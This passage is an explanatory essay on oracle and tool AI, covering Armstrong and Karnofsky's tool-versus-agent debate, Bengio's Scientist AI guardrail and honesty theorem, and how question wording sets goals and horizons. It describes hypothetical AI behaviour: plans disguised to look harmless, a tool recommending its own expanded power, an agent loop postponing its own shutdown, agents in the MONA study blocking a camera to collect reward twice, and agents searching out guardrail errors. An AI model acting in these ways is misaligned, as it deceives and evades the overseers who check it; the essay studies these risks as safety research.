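He stopped short of calling a person's approval worthless. He had thought a good deal about what a human's approval of an AI's suggestion adds, and how much, but admitted, "I haven't made too much progress on saying it precisely anyway". Part of the difficulty is surely that the gain depends on the person carrying out the suggestion. The thoughtful driver's approval saved a cake, but the obedient driver's would have added almost nothing.

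### Plans shaped by their reader

Armstrong tested the idea in *Tools versus agents* (2012) by imagining an AI tasked with preventing human suffering. It might find two plans, to kill everyone or to cure every disease. An agent could carry out the first, while a tool would display both and let people choose the second. Armstrong expected a real list to be much longer, with many ways of killing or lobotomising everyone and perhaps no acceptable plan. He still thought the list would be useful because its readers would see that the AI had misunderstood them and could correct it.

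The person also offers some protection while a plan is being carried out. Suppose the plan is to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the population. An agent could start on this itself, but people following instructions would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, even if the wording disguised what they were doing. The plan would then fail, so a tool that predicted their reaction would not propose it.

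Unfortunately, the same prediction favours plans that people won't stop, including those they would want to stop if they understood them. Some invented numbers show how, assuming that an abandoned plan scores nothing:

| Plan | Score if people finish it | Chance they finish it after reading it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly murderous | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Harmless | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Harmful but looks harmless | 95 | 90% | 85.5 |

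If the tool ranks plans by the first column of numbers, the murderous plan comes first and the reader rejects it. She then moves down the list and accepts the plan that only looks harmless. If the tool ranks plans by the last column, the harmless-looking plan comes first. Under either ranking, the display helps her recognize that the murderous plan is dangerous, but not that the harmless-looking one is.

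A friendlier description of a plan doesn't change its place in the first ranking but can raise it in the second. If the description raises the chance of completion from 90% to 95%, the disguised plan's score rises from 85.5 to about 90, so the second ranking favors choosing descriptions for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's line 3 could describe either ranking, depending on whether "action" means carrying a plan through or showing it to someone. A commenter under Armstrong's post defended the safer reading, in which a tool reports the highest-scoring plans without trying to make its report achieve anything.

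Even on that view, the person in the loop depends on the summary. The most efficient plan for killing everyone would consist of computer commands, a grant to a certain laboratory and an email to a politician, without using the word "kill". Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise was nearly the whole problem. If the program counts a summary as good when people in the future would agree that it was, a plan that rewires their brains to agree gets the highest score. People can't settle on a better criterion just by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the samples summarise. Practice on toy problems would help, but it wouldn't guarantee honest summaries of plans on a far larger scale.

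Armstrong added another difficulty in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). A good plan makes the best use of everything the asker has, including the AI itself, so the best plan may be to give the AI more to do. A tool with no wish to act could still recommend replacing `report` with `execute`. Armstrong judged a tool AI safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

### What the tool's defenders can answer

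Several of Armstrong's readers thought he had assumed an AI whose reasoning nobody could inspect. One pointed out that many systems at the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and suggested that weaker AIs could help people monitor stronger ones. If the person reading a plan can inspect the reasoning behind it, a misleading summary is much less of a threat. Another commenter replied that most methods then in use were already harder to read than that.

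Karnofsky also has an argument that doesn't require the reader to catch every bad plan. He mainly objected that the institute wanted to prove an AI safe in theory before running it, and he believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback. Displaying a plan gives the programmer feedback before anyone acts on it. If her tool recommends mass murder, she learns what an agent with the same first five lines might have done, without anyone dying. This is a good reason to start with `report` even if the reader is fallible, but a weaker reason to rely on her permanently. Karnofsky himself expected people to automate more as their confidence grew.

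His confidence in the tool approach fell over the next four years. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled suspecting that experts had a good reason for ignoring the institute's warnings, quite possibly the distinction between tools and agents. After getting to know people in the field, he concluded that there was no established group of experts on the question. A longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, adds that he had not seen any AI researchers use his argument.

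It also gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. And both reinforcement learning and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. The first reason undermines his prediction about what people would build. The second weakens the safety argument more, because a person who can't see how the tool reached its answer has much less to consider. He still thought the approach had some potential.

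Karnofsky later argued in the blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that if current methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely unless people take specific countermeasures. But in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he rejects the view that we are doomed if such AI arrives soon.

The essay *Keep The Future Human* revives the tool view in a different form. It proposes combining several AIs with ordinary software into a system that is highly general and highly capable, although no component comes close to general intelligence alone. People would monitor how the components work together, so they could check intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The cake driver, for instance, could see that no part of her app had checked road surfaces. This addresses Yudkowsky's point about explanation better than a final summary does, provided that people can follow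 what passes between the components. Some of the components could still be black boxes.

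## The view that an honest predictor can be asked about actions and stay safe

The safety of Karnofsky's tool depends on the person who reads its plans, whereas Yoshua Bengio wants safety to come from the way the machine learns to answer. He leads LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without preferring any outcome. Fortune (2026) described the aim as an AI with no goals of its own, which would not try to persuade or flatter anyone. Bengio thinks people could even build a safe agent from Scientist AI's answers.

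### Three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes Scientist AI as having two parts. A world model generates theories of what causes what and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data. An inference machine then answers questions with probabilities, averaging over the theories according to their weights. If two theories about a new chemical have equal weight, and one implies that it is poisonous while the other implies that it is harmless, the system should put the chance of poison at 50% instead of giving a confident yes or no.

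Bengio and his co-authors argue that a dangerous agent needs affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which they call the three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. All three come in degrees, and they think that removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI.

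Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. It can output only probabilities, and its training should give it no goal. The paper compares it to a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, for example by labeling photographs as cats or dogs. A classifier that learns only to match the probabilities in its data has no goal in this sense, but it has a preference if its developers artificially give cats twice the weight of dogs.

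The loop restores both restricted pillars, because the executor provides the affordances and the question provides the goal. Bengio and his co-authors warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and having an outside program carry out the answers. Their main technical remedy is a second copy of the system that blocks answers that are too risky. They add that no technical remedy will be enough without laws and treaties.

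### Other routes to an agent

The same paper examines how agency might arise unintentionally, including through memory. An agent usually has to keep track of what it is pursuing, so Scientist AI starts afresh with each question and gives the same answer to the same words. The loop bypasses this safeguard, as it does Bostrom's resets, by including the history in the next question.

Asking for plans is also risky, even if training never rewarded the system for success. The plans most likely to succeed may be the ones a reward-seeking agent would choose, including steps that help with almost any goal, such as gathering money or avoiding shutdown. If a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, the best-scoring plan may exploit a loophole in them.

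Some questions have several correct answers, so the oracle could choose among them according to a hidden preference. If voters trusted the oracle enough, for example, predicting that either candidate would win an election could make it happen. A question with an impossible premise is worse, because any answer fits it. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so if A is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero. The proposed safeguard is for the system to refuse questions with impossible premises and be wary of those with nearly impossible ones.

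A theory could also fit the data while containing a hidden agenda. The preference for short theories makes this less likely, since every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight. An agenda that took only 10 bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less probable. The authors expect a real agenda to need many more bits, but say the threat needs more research.

### Asking for success and safety together

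In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) suggested that a non-agentic AI might be a path to safe agents. A year later, he told 80,000 Hours that this could be done by asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and using the answers to decide what to do.

Let U mean that the action achieves the user's goal and S that it meets the safety goal. An agent that considers only the user's goal follows this rule:

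a* = argmaxₐ P(U | s, a)

The simplest agent built on Bengio's question follows this one:

a* = argmaxₐ P(U and S | s, a)

As before, s is the situation and a is an action. The joint rule is Armstrong's formula with a score of 1 for outcomes that meet both goals and 0 for all others.

Suppose a farmer wants to get rid of the rats in her barn, and her safety goal is that no pet comes to harm. For simplicity, assume that success and safety are independent, so the probability of both is the product of their individual probabilities.

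| Action | Chance the rats go | Chance no pet comes to harm | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter poison | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Put poison in locked boxes | 90% | 97% | 87.3% |
| Set traps | 80% | 99.9% | 79.9% |

If she considers only the rats, she scatters poison. The joint question leads her to the locked boxes, which is better, but it lets a higher chance of success make up for greater risk. The boxes are thirty times as risky for pets as the traps, and they would still rank first if the risk were 11%, because they get rid of more rats. The joint rule also never recommends doing nothing if some action could meet both goals. Leaving the barn alone is perfectly safe but has no chance of removing the rats, so its joint probability is zero.

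If the farmer won't accept a risk above 1%, she needs a separate limit. A guardrail provides one by querying the predictor about harm alone and blocking any action whose risk exceeds the limit, which leaves only the traps. Bengio wants his agent to have both a guardrail and a part that chooses actions, with one network answering the questions about harm and about which action to take.

### Separating what people say from what is true

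All of this requires honest probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and his colleagues, sets out the conditions for training a predictor to give them. By "honest" they mean that the answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects of giving them, though an honest predictor can still be wrong.

Ordinary language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so a question about the best action tends to produce what somebody would say is best. For Scientist AI, software would first separate plain facts in the training data from claims that people made. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements would count as plain facts. Most statements would instead become records that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward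 would become a record that its FAQ stated this in 2025.

The predictor has to explain why each record exists, and one possible explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. It therefore learns to estimate the probability of the claim, even on subjects such as politics where the data contain hardly any plain facts. Users can then ask about the world instead of what people say about it, which should keep a forecast question from turning into an imitation question. The café owner would learn what her freezer is likely to do, which may differ from what an engineer would write.

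Bengio also hopes to stop the predictor from picking up human goals. He thinks current models acquire drives such as self-preservation partly by imitating people. In the sorted data, a passage in which someone pleads for his life serves as evidence about that person rather than as an example to copy.

The authors specify what the sorting must achieve but offer no finished method. They also assume that a predictor which learns to tell claims from facts in mathematics and science will also do so correctly in human affairs. Asked about this in the interview, Bengio said the likely failure was a lack of confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would make the system less useful but not dishonest.

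### Training that ignores consequences

The other main requirement is consequence invariance. Developers must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause or might cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, which Bengio once condemned with a slide reading "Reinforcement learning is evil". It also rules out releasing five versions and keeping the one whose forecasts proved most accurate, because developers might be selecting the version that was best at making its forecasts come true.

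The predictor can still learn about consequences. Developers may ask it what would happen if they released a given answer, and train it to give the reply that existing data support. They may also record what happens after a release and add it to a later version's data. So the café owner's results could go into her next question and eventually into a new training run, but nobody could use them to reward the oracle for a cold freezer.

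The formal definition of consequence invariance uses a symmetry between two futures that are equally probable under the system's starting assumptions. If the two futures are swapped throughout, a consequence-invariant training process must treat the resulting predictor the same as the original, so it cannot favour either future.

In an example from the paper, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the forecast influences the move. If the predictor gives "up" any chance between 25% and 75%, such as 60%, the number really does have that chance of going up. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by making "up" more likely below 10 and "down" more likely above it. But up and down are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the number up from 5 must push it down just as hard from −5. It therefore cannot bring the number to 10 from every starting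 point.

The predictor could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, and the paper does not analyse this for realistic cases. The paper also applies the requirement to the training process, not to every predictor that training produces. A partly trained predictor can make lopsided errors, and the paper needs a further argument that these are unlikely to be dangerous.

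### The guardrail and the theorem

In the proposed design, the predictor's answers do not go straight to the user. They pass through a scaffold, a program that puts questions to the predictor and decides what to release. The scaffold asks how likely some harmful event H would be if it released an answer, and how likely if it gave none. It compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if

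log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α

People must choose the threshold α. On this scale, tripling a small risk can count for more than doubling a large one. With α set at 1, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, an increase of 1.1, but release one that raised it from 10% to 20%, an increase of 0.8.

The guardrail fails if the predictor behind it gives false reassurance. The authors call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, over the whole period of use, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. Their main theorem is that, at every step of training,

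P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If no group starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

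The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

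The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this figure only for a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the share could be much larger, because a single misunderstanding about vulnerable people could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 100 had that misunderstanding, the share would be 1 in 100.

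Nobody can currently calculate C or R directly. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove that R is small. For readers who doubt the claim about C, the paper argues as a fallback that the predictor should approach the ideal one with enough computing power. The ideal predictor's guarded answers are safe if the guardrail is adequate, but this argument does not show that predictors produced earlier in training are safe.

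The argument requires an adequate guardrail, which is a substantial condition, and checking each answer separately does not ensure that it is met. Suppose the risk of harm starts at 0.1% and each of 100 answers adds 0.05 to the log-odds. With α set at 1, every answer passes easily, but if the increases add up, the risk ends at about 13%. The argument also requires that nobody has chosen the training data to steer the predictor, and that the designers have picked a suitable H.

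### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns misaligned goals that arise inside the predictor. It does not cover people using an honest predictor to cause harm, mistakes due to too little data or computing power, dangers that the data do not reveal, questions designed to trick the system, or interactions between several predictors. The authors also exclude the safety of agents built on the predictor. They write that a whole system may be agentic even if its predictor is not, and they leave the design of a Scientist AI agent to later work.

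So the guarantee covers only the predictor, not the loop. If its conditions hold, an executor has good reason to believe that the predictor isn't coordinating false answers to serve an aim of its own. But the goal in the question, or the actions chosen to reach it, could still be harmful, as when the farmer scatters poison based on honest figures.

In the April 2026 interview, Bengio said he was working on an agentic version and could reuse the same kind of mathematics for it. No paper on that version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. LawZero's research page lists none, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits *Safety from Honesty*. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper from September, still treats the predictor as a supervisor for a separate agent. For instance, the agent might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the consequences.

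### When labels become moves

One objection to calling the predictor non-agentic is that the term describes how people use a system more than the system itself. Suppose a programmer trains a classifier on a fixed collection of old games to label each legal chess move with the probability that it leads to a win. She then writes a short program that plays the move with the highest probability. The result is a chess player, perhaps a strong one, although nothing inside the classifier has changed.

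A defender of Bengio can accept that the classifier and the short program together make a player. An agent is worrying because it may choose everything it outputs for its effects, including what it tells the people in charge. An agent trying to win might lie about a move to stop them interfering. The classifier does not select its labels for their effects. They depend on the old games, not on how anyone uses them, so it would give the same labels to someone who wanted to lose and always played the lowest-rated move.

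This answers the objection for the classifier, but only partly for the player. Suppose a company uses the loop to finish a project, and an operator plans to shut the system down on Friday. One possible action is to move the shutdown to next month in her calendar. An honest predictor would correctly say that this action gives the project a better chance of success, and a program that maximises that chance would then change the calendar. The system as a whole would avoid shutdown even though the predictor was honest and had no goal of surviving.

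The joint question prevents this only if the safety goal counts tampering with the calendar as a failure. Honesty still helps, because if the operator asks whether the plan will delay the shutdown, she should get a truthful answer, or at worst an uncertain one. Bengio says the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. By contrast, an agent with its own reasons to stay switched on could confidently deny that the plan will cause a delay.

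### Searching for the guardrail's mistakes

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, recalled an earlier criticism that it would be too easy to turn the oracle into an agent by asking about each action and picking the best. Bengio agreed that his agent would do roughly this, but said it must avoid over-optimisation. Every neural network makes mistakes, and an agent that searches widely enough may find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves.

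For example, if a guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000 and the agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming independent errors. Even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, picking the highest score favours actions whose risks the predictor has underestimated, just as picking the best of 1,024 menus favoured a forecast that was too high.

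Bengio thinks the guardrail has no hope against an agent trained separately to defeat it. There are also theoretical reasons for pessimism. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. In July 2025, cryptographers showed that a filter weaker than the model it guards can be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

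His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that neither can outsmart the other. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are. Developers could then reject actions whose risk is too uncertain, and train the agent to avoid them. If the farmer's system put the risk of a new poison at 0.5%, with a range from 0.1% to 6%, it would reject the poison because the top of the range exceeds her 1% limit.

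This removes the training pressure to find loopholes, which is an improvement over a separate agent. But an error in a shared network can distort several estimates at once. If the network models a poison incorrectly, it may both overestimate the effect on rats and underestimate the danger to pets. The range helps only if the network can detect when its estimates are unreliable.

The guarantee Bengio hopes to give would cover only harms that are hard to cause, meaning those that a network with random settings would almost never cause. An agent could still do simpler damage, such as deleting the wrong file. The guarantee would also require training a network from scratch. For the agent, that network would have to be comparable to the leading models, which LawZero cannot afford to train. Adapting an existing model would cost much less but lose the guarantee.

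Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be that solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. In response, Bengio proposes building the guardrail first. It needs less computing power than the full agent, and companies could add it to their existing agents.

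## How the questions set the goal

All three views assume that the oracle receives a question it can answer. The oracle can't answer "What should I do next?" without more information. If a baker asked only that, it could not know whether she wanted to earn more, work less or win a bread competition, and each aim might call for a different action. Her question needs a goal, a horizon (how far ahead outcomes count when she compares actions) and an assumption about what she will do after the next step.

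### What an action is worth

Anyone who programs a computer to make a series of decisions has to spell these things out. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of notes for a machine-learning course, defines the value of taking action a in situation s with h steps left. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the definition is:

Qₕ(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × Vₕ₋₁(s′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for the action, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to situation s′. Vₕ₋₁(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ over the remaining steps. R encodes the goal, and h sets the horizon. V depends on how later actions are chosen, since a situation is worth more to someone who will handle it well. The notes mostly cover the case where every later action is the best possible one, but a similar formula works for someone who follows any other fixed rule.

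In an example from the notes, someone can reach a reward of 5 in one step or a reward of 100 in two. She should take the 5 if she has one step left and head for the 100 if she has two, even though her situation and goal are the same in both cases.

### Five days of flour

Say the baker runs a stall at a five-day fair and wants to earn as much as possible. She earns £180 a day with good flour. Cheap flour earns her £20 more on the day she uses it, but disappointed customers cost her £60 the next day, whichever flour she uses then.

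| What she does each morning | Flour she uses | Earnings over the fair |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what will earn most today | Cheap every day | £200 + 4 × £140 = £760 |
| Uses good flour without asking | Good every day | 5 × £180 = £900 |
| Asks what will earn most by the end of the fair | Good for four days, cheap on the last | 4 × £180 + £200 = £920 |

The oracle's five answers are all correct. By Tuesday morning, Monday's damage can't be undone, so cheap flour really will earn £20 more that day. But the baker who asks only about the current day ends up £140 worse off than if she had never consulted the oracle.

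Using cheap flour on the last day is good advice only if the stall then closes for good. If she sells to the same customers on the sixth day, she starts that day £60 down, so even with the extra £20 she is £40 worse off overall. When a question sets a deadline, results after that deadline don't affect which action the oracle recommends.

She could also keep asking about today and subtract her own guess at tomorrow's loss from the forecast for cheap flour. Any guess above £20 would lead her to choose good flour, so she doesn't need to know that the actual loss is £60.

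*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division of labour to training AI systems at Google DeepMind. The system learns to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's score for how useful each step looks for the future. In one test, a simulated agent had to push only one block into a hole, in view of a camera. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one of the blocks and then collect the reward twice, but the agent that looked one step ahead, guided by the overseer's score, did not.

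This work concerns training, not the wording of questions, but it suggests that a longer horizon lets an answer take account of more consequences while also allowing more unwanted ways of meeting the stated goal. The drawback of the overseer's method is that the system won't learn a brilliant plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

### What she will do afterwards

Philosophers have long disputed whether the best action depends on what someone could do later or on what she would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) presents the standard case. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and does the work, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. But if she agreed, she would in fact never get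 round to it, and the student would get no offer.

Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do, while actualists say she ought to decline, given what she would actually do if she agreed. An oracle has to take a side whenever it recommends the first step of a plan. Suppose agreeing and following through scores 100, declining scores 60, and agreeing without following through scores 0. Agreeing is then the better choice only if the chance that she follows through is above 60%. Two oracles with the same knowledge could therefore give her opposite advice if one assumes she will behave at her best and the other predicts she will behave as usual.

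The loop narrows this gap. People may fail to do the best thing later because they don't know what it is, and a professor who can ask again next week has less of that problem. (Asking again won't make her any less lazy.)

But a plan that relies on further questions goes wrong if the questions stop. The café owner's oracle might tell her to take the freezer's fan apart on Friday, as part of a plan that depends on her asking on Saturday how to reassemble it. If she is away until Monday, the fan stays in pieces and the freezer warms up. Her question should have included the fact that she would be away for the weekend.

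### Who fills each gap

Who supplies the goal, the horizon and the assumption about later steps depends on the kind of question.

| | Forecast question | Recommendation question | Imitation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The asker, when she ranks the outcomes | The asker's words, as the oracle interprets them | The person or system imitated |
| Horizon | The asker, by choosing how far ahead to ask | The asker if she states one, otherwise the oracle | The person or system imitated |
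| Later steps | The asker's stated plan, or the oracle's prediction of what she will do | Usually the oracle's own plan | What the person or system imitated would do next |

Asking for forecasts leaves the most of the goal for the asker to decide, so the baker could use one set of forecasts for three goals. But she can only rank batches by the outcomes she asked about. If she asks only about profit and waste, the forecasts won't show that the largest batch would keep her assistant at work until midnight, so that won't affect her choice. By deciding what to ask, she sets part of the goal before she sees any outcomes.

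When someone asks an oracle to recommend an action, the oracle has to rank the options itself, which means turning the asker's words into a rule for scoring outcomes, as the first line of Karnofsky's program did. Bengio's question, which asks about success and safety together, gives the oracle two phrases to interpret instead of one. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace treats a person's direction and a machine's own goals as rough substitutes. If a job has to be directed at a goal, either the person or the machine must direct it, and the less the person specifies, the more the machine must supply.

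Suppose the baker asks an imitation question, such as what the owner of the best bakery in town would do. The owner might be about to retire and have no interest in next year's customers. He might also start a difficult dough because he can rescue it by feel on the second day, which she can't do. She wanted his skill, but the answer also depends on how far ahead he looks and what he would do in later steps.

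### Opening late

A question can specify all of this and still be ambiguous, because "if" has two meanings in a forecast. For example, a shop owner wants to meet a daily sales target and is deciding when to open. The shop's records cover 100 holidays and 100 ordinary days.

| | Days opened late | Target met | Days opened early | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
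| Ordinary days | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All days | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The upper rows show that opening early does better by 20 points on both holidays and ordinary days. The bottom row seems to favour opening late only because the shop usually opens late on holidays, when business is better anyway.

Conditioning on an action means picking out the days when it happened and seeing how they went. Intervening means making it happen and working out what follows, ignoring whatever usually determines it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out both calculations. With d for the kind of day, a for the opening time and o for the result, they are:

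Conditioning: P(o | a) = Σ_d P(o | d, a) × P(d | a)

Intervening: P(o | do(a)) = Σ_d P(o | d, a) × P(d)

They differ only in the last term. Conditioning weights the two kinds of day by how common they are among days with that opening time, so holidays get a weight of 80% for late opening and 20% for early opening. Intervening weights them by how common they are overall, which is half and half, because changing the opening time doesn't change whether the day is a holiday. With these equal weights, the chance of meeting the target is 45% if the owner makes the shop open late (half of 70% plus half of 20%) and 65% if she makes it open early.

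The owner of this shop, like anyone who wants to know what her own action would change, needs the second calculation, but the wording of her question doesn't guarantee that she gets it. The answer to "How do we do when we open late?" is 60%, and that may well be the answer to "What are our chances if we open late?" too.

Reversing the question doesn't help either. She might tell the oracle to assume that the shop has met today's target and ask when it opened. The shop met its target on 110 days and had opened late on 60 of them, so "late" is the likelier answer, at 55%. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this way of planning fails in general. When the system assumes success, it draws conclusions about hidden circumstances that the asker has no grounds for believing, in this case that today is probably a holiday.

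The records alone aren't enough to determine which calculation is right. Suppose the same numbers described days with and without a queue outside at opening time, and that opening late caused the queue. Opening late would then really raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and correcting for the queue would be a mistake. An oracle therefore has to know what causes what before it can say what an action would do.

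Some philosophers think conditioning is the right way to choose in certain cases. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand. Conditioning favours leaving the thousand, since people who do so usually find the million, while intervening favours taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is already inside.

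Conditioning looks worse in another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, where a parasite makes people fond of cats. Someone who conditions will refuse to stroke a kitten, because stroking it is evidence of infection, even though it doesn't cause infection. Over a series of actions, conditioning also requires a choice that intervening does not, because either the next action or the whole future plan could count as evidence, and the two can lead to different decisions.

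The shop owner can avoid the dispute by telling the oracle what kind of day it is, because both calculations then recommend opening early. In general, the two calculations agree once the description includes everything that influences both the action and the result, so an asker has good reason to describe her situation fully.

### Copying someone who knew more

Imitation questions have a version of the same problem. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A system learns from records of her choices and their results, but nobody tells it where the prize is.

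A system watches a woman who knows which of two boxes holds a prize. It can't predict which box she will open, but once she has opened one, it correctly predicts that she will find the prize. If the system then has to choose a box by doing what she would do, it picks one at random, which gives it a one-half chance of finding the prize. It still predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as if she had made it.

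The café owner could run into this by asking what an experienced refrigeration engineer would do next. Engineers may often respond to a warm freezer by replacing the relay that starts the compressor, but only after testing it and finding it faulty. The owner, who has no tester, replaces the relay because the oracle named it, then tells the oracle she has done so. If the oracle treats her report as an engineer's, it will infer that the old relay was broken and that the freezer is now fixed.

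The remedy is for the system to treat the actions it suggested as interventions and only their results as evidence. The owner can help by writing "I replaced the relay because you suggested it, and the display still reads −9". Ortega and colleagues also show that developers can train a system to make this distinction. The problem is smaller when the system has the information the expert had, which is another reason to give it full descriptions.

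### A cure as worded

The oracle can also get its facts right but serve the wrong goal. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a user called Viliam_Bur imagined a patient who asks how to get rid of his disease most cheaply. The oracle replies that he won't get rid of it, that he will soon die in terrible pain, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. Horrified, the patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease without any spending on treatment.

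Another commenter objected that the answer was wrong by the oracle's own standard, because it had said the disease would not go away. Viliam_Bur replied that the builders might have asked for an answer that was both technically correct and cheap. The patient died soon and in pain, so the prediction was technically correct.

Yudkowsky borrowed the example for his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and added that if an oracle scored its answers by how happy the patient ended up, it would favour answers that persuaded him to take drugs.

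In this story the oracle's answer does harm by frightening its reader, but the wording of the question would be a problem even if the answer had no effect on anyone's mood. The patient asked for the disease to end at the lowest price and forgot to say that he wanted to survive. If the disease is fatal, doing nothing ends it for free when he dies, so doing nothing ranks above a £4,000 treatment that cures him.

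A forecast question would have exposed the gap. If he had asked "What happens if I do nothing?", the oracle would have answered that he would probably be dead within a year, and he would have seen the problem himself. The recommendation "do nothing" leaves out that forecast and sounds rather reassuring.

Any human doctor would assume that the patient wanted to live, and today's chatbots almost certainly would too, so this crude failure is now unlikely. Bostrom thought a genie should ideally try to follow people's intentions rather than their exact words. But an oracle can understand most of what someone wants and still miss something. The patient may care more about being well enough for his daughter's wedding in June than about living a year longer, and the oracle couldn't tell that from his question.

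The oracle could describe the results of its plan before he agrees to it. Grace points out in her notes on Bostrom's chapter that such a preview has to be a summary, and that a system with a mistaken idea of someone's values may leave out details that matter to that person. The preview helps most when the system has already identified something that might bother him.

Another gap appears when the goal refers to a reading instead of what it measures. The café owner asked for a colder freezer. If she had asked for a lower number on the display, putting an ice pack against the sensor would have quickly met her request without cooling the freezer. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that this flaw is built into AIXI, because people can give it goals about any pattern in its sensory input but not about the outside world.

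### When the question changes

Each round of the loop is a new question, and the goal can change between rounds even if the wording stays the same. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent that always looks two steps ahead and so earns nothing. The example also works with a fruit cake that improves with age, which the baker could sell for £30 today, £40 tomorrow, £45 the day after, then £48, then £50, and so on towards £60.

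Every morning she asks how to earn the most from the cake by the end of tomorrow. The best plan is to wait today and sell it tomorrow for £40. The next morning, the best plan is to wait again and sell it a day later for £45, and so she never sells the cake, even though she follows perfect advice every morning.

If she instead asks what will earn the most by Friday, she sells it on Friday. She can also avoid the trap without a deadline by counting money as worth 10% less for each day she has to wait. The £45 on the third day is then worth £36.45 on the first, slightly more than any other day's price discounted the same way. When she asks again on the second or third day, she gets the same plan.

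Lattimore and Hutter prove that a series of questions never leads to a change of plan, whatever the situation, if and only if the relative weights on the remaining days stay the same from one question to the next. A fixed deadline meets this condition, but a two-day window doesn't. Small departures from the condition can do only limited damage, so the baker need not be perfectly consistent.

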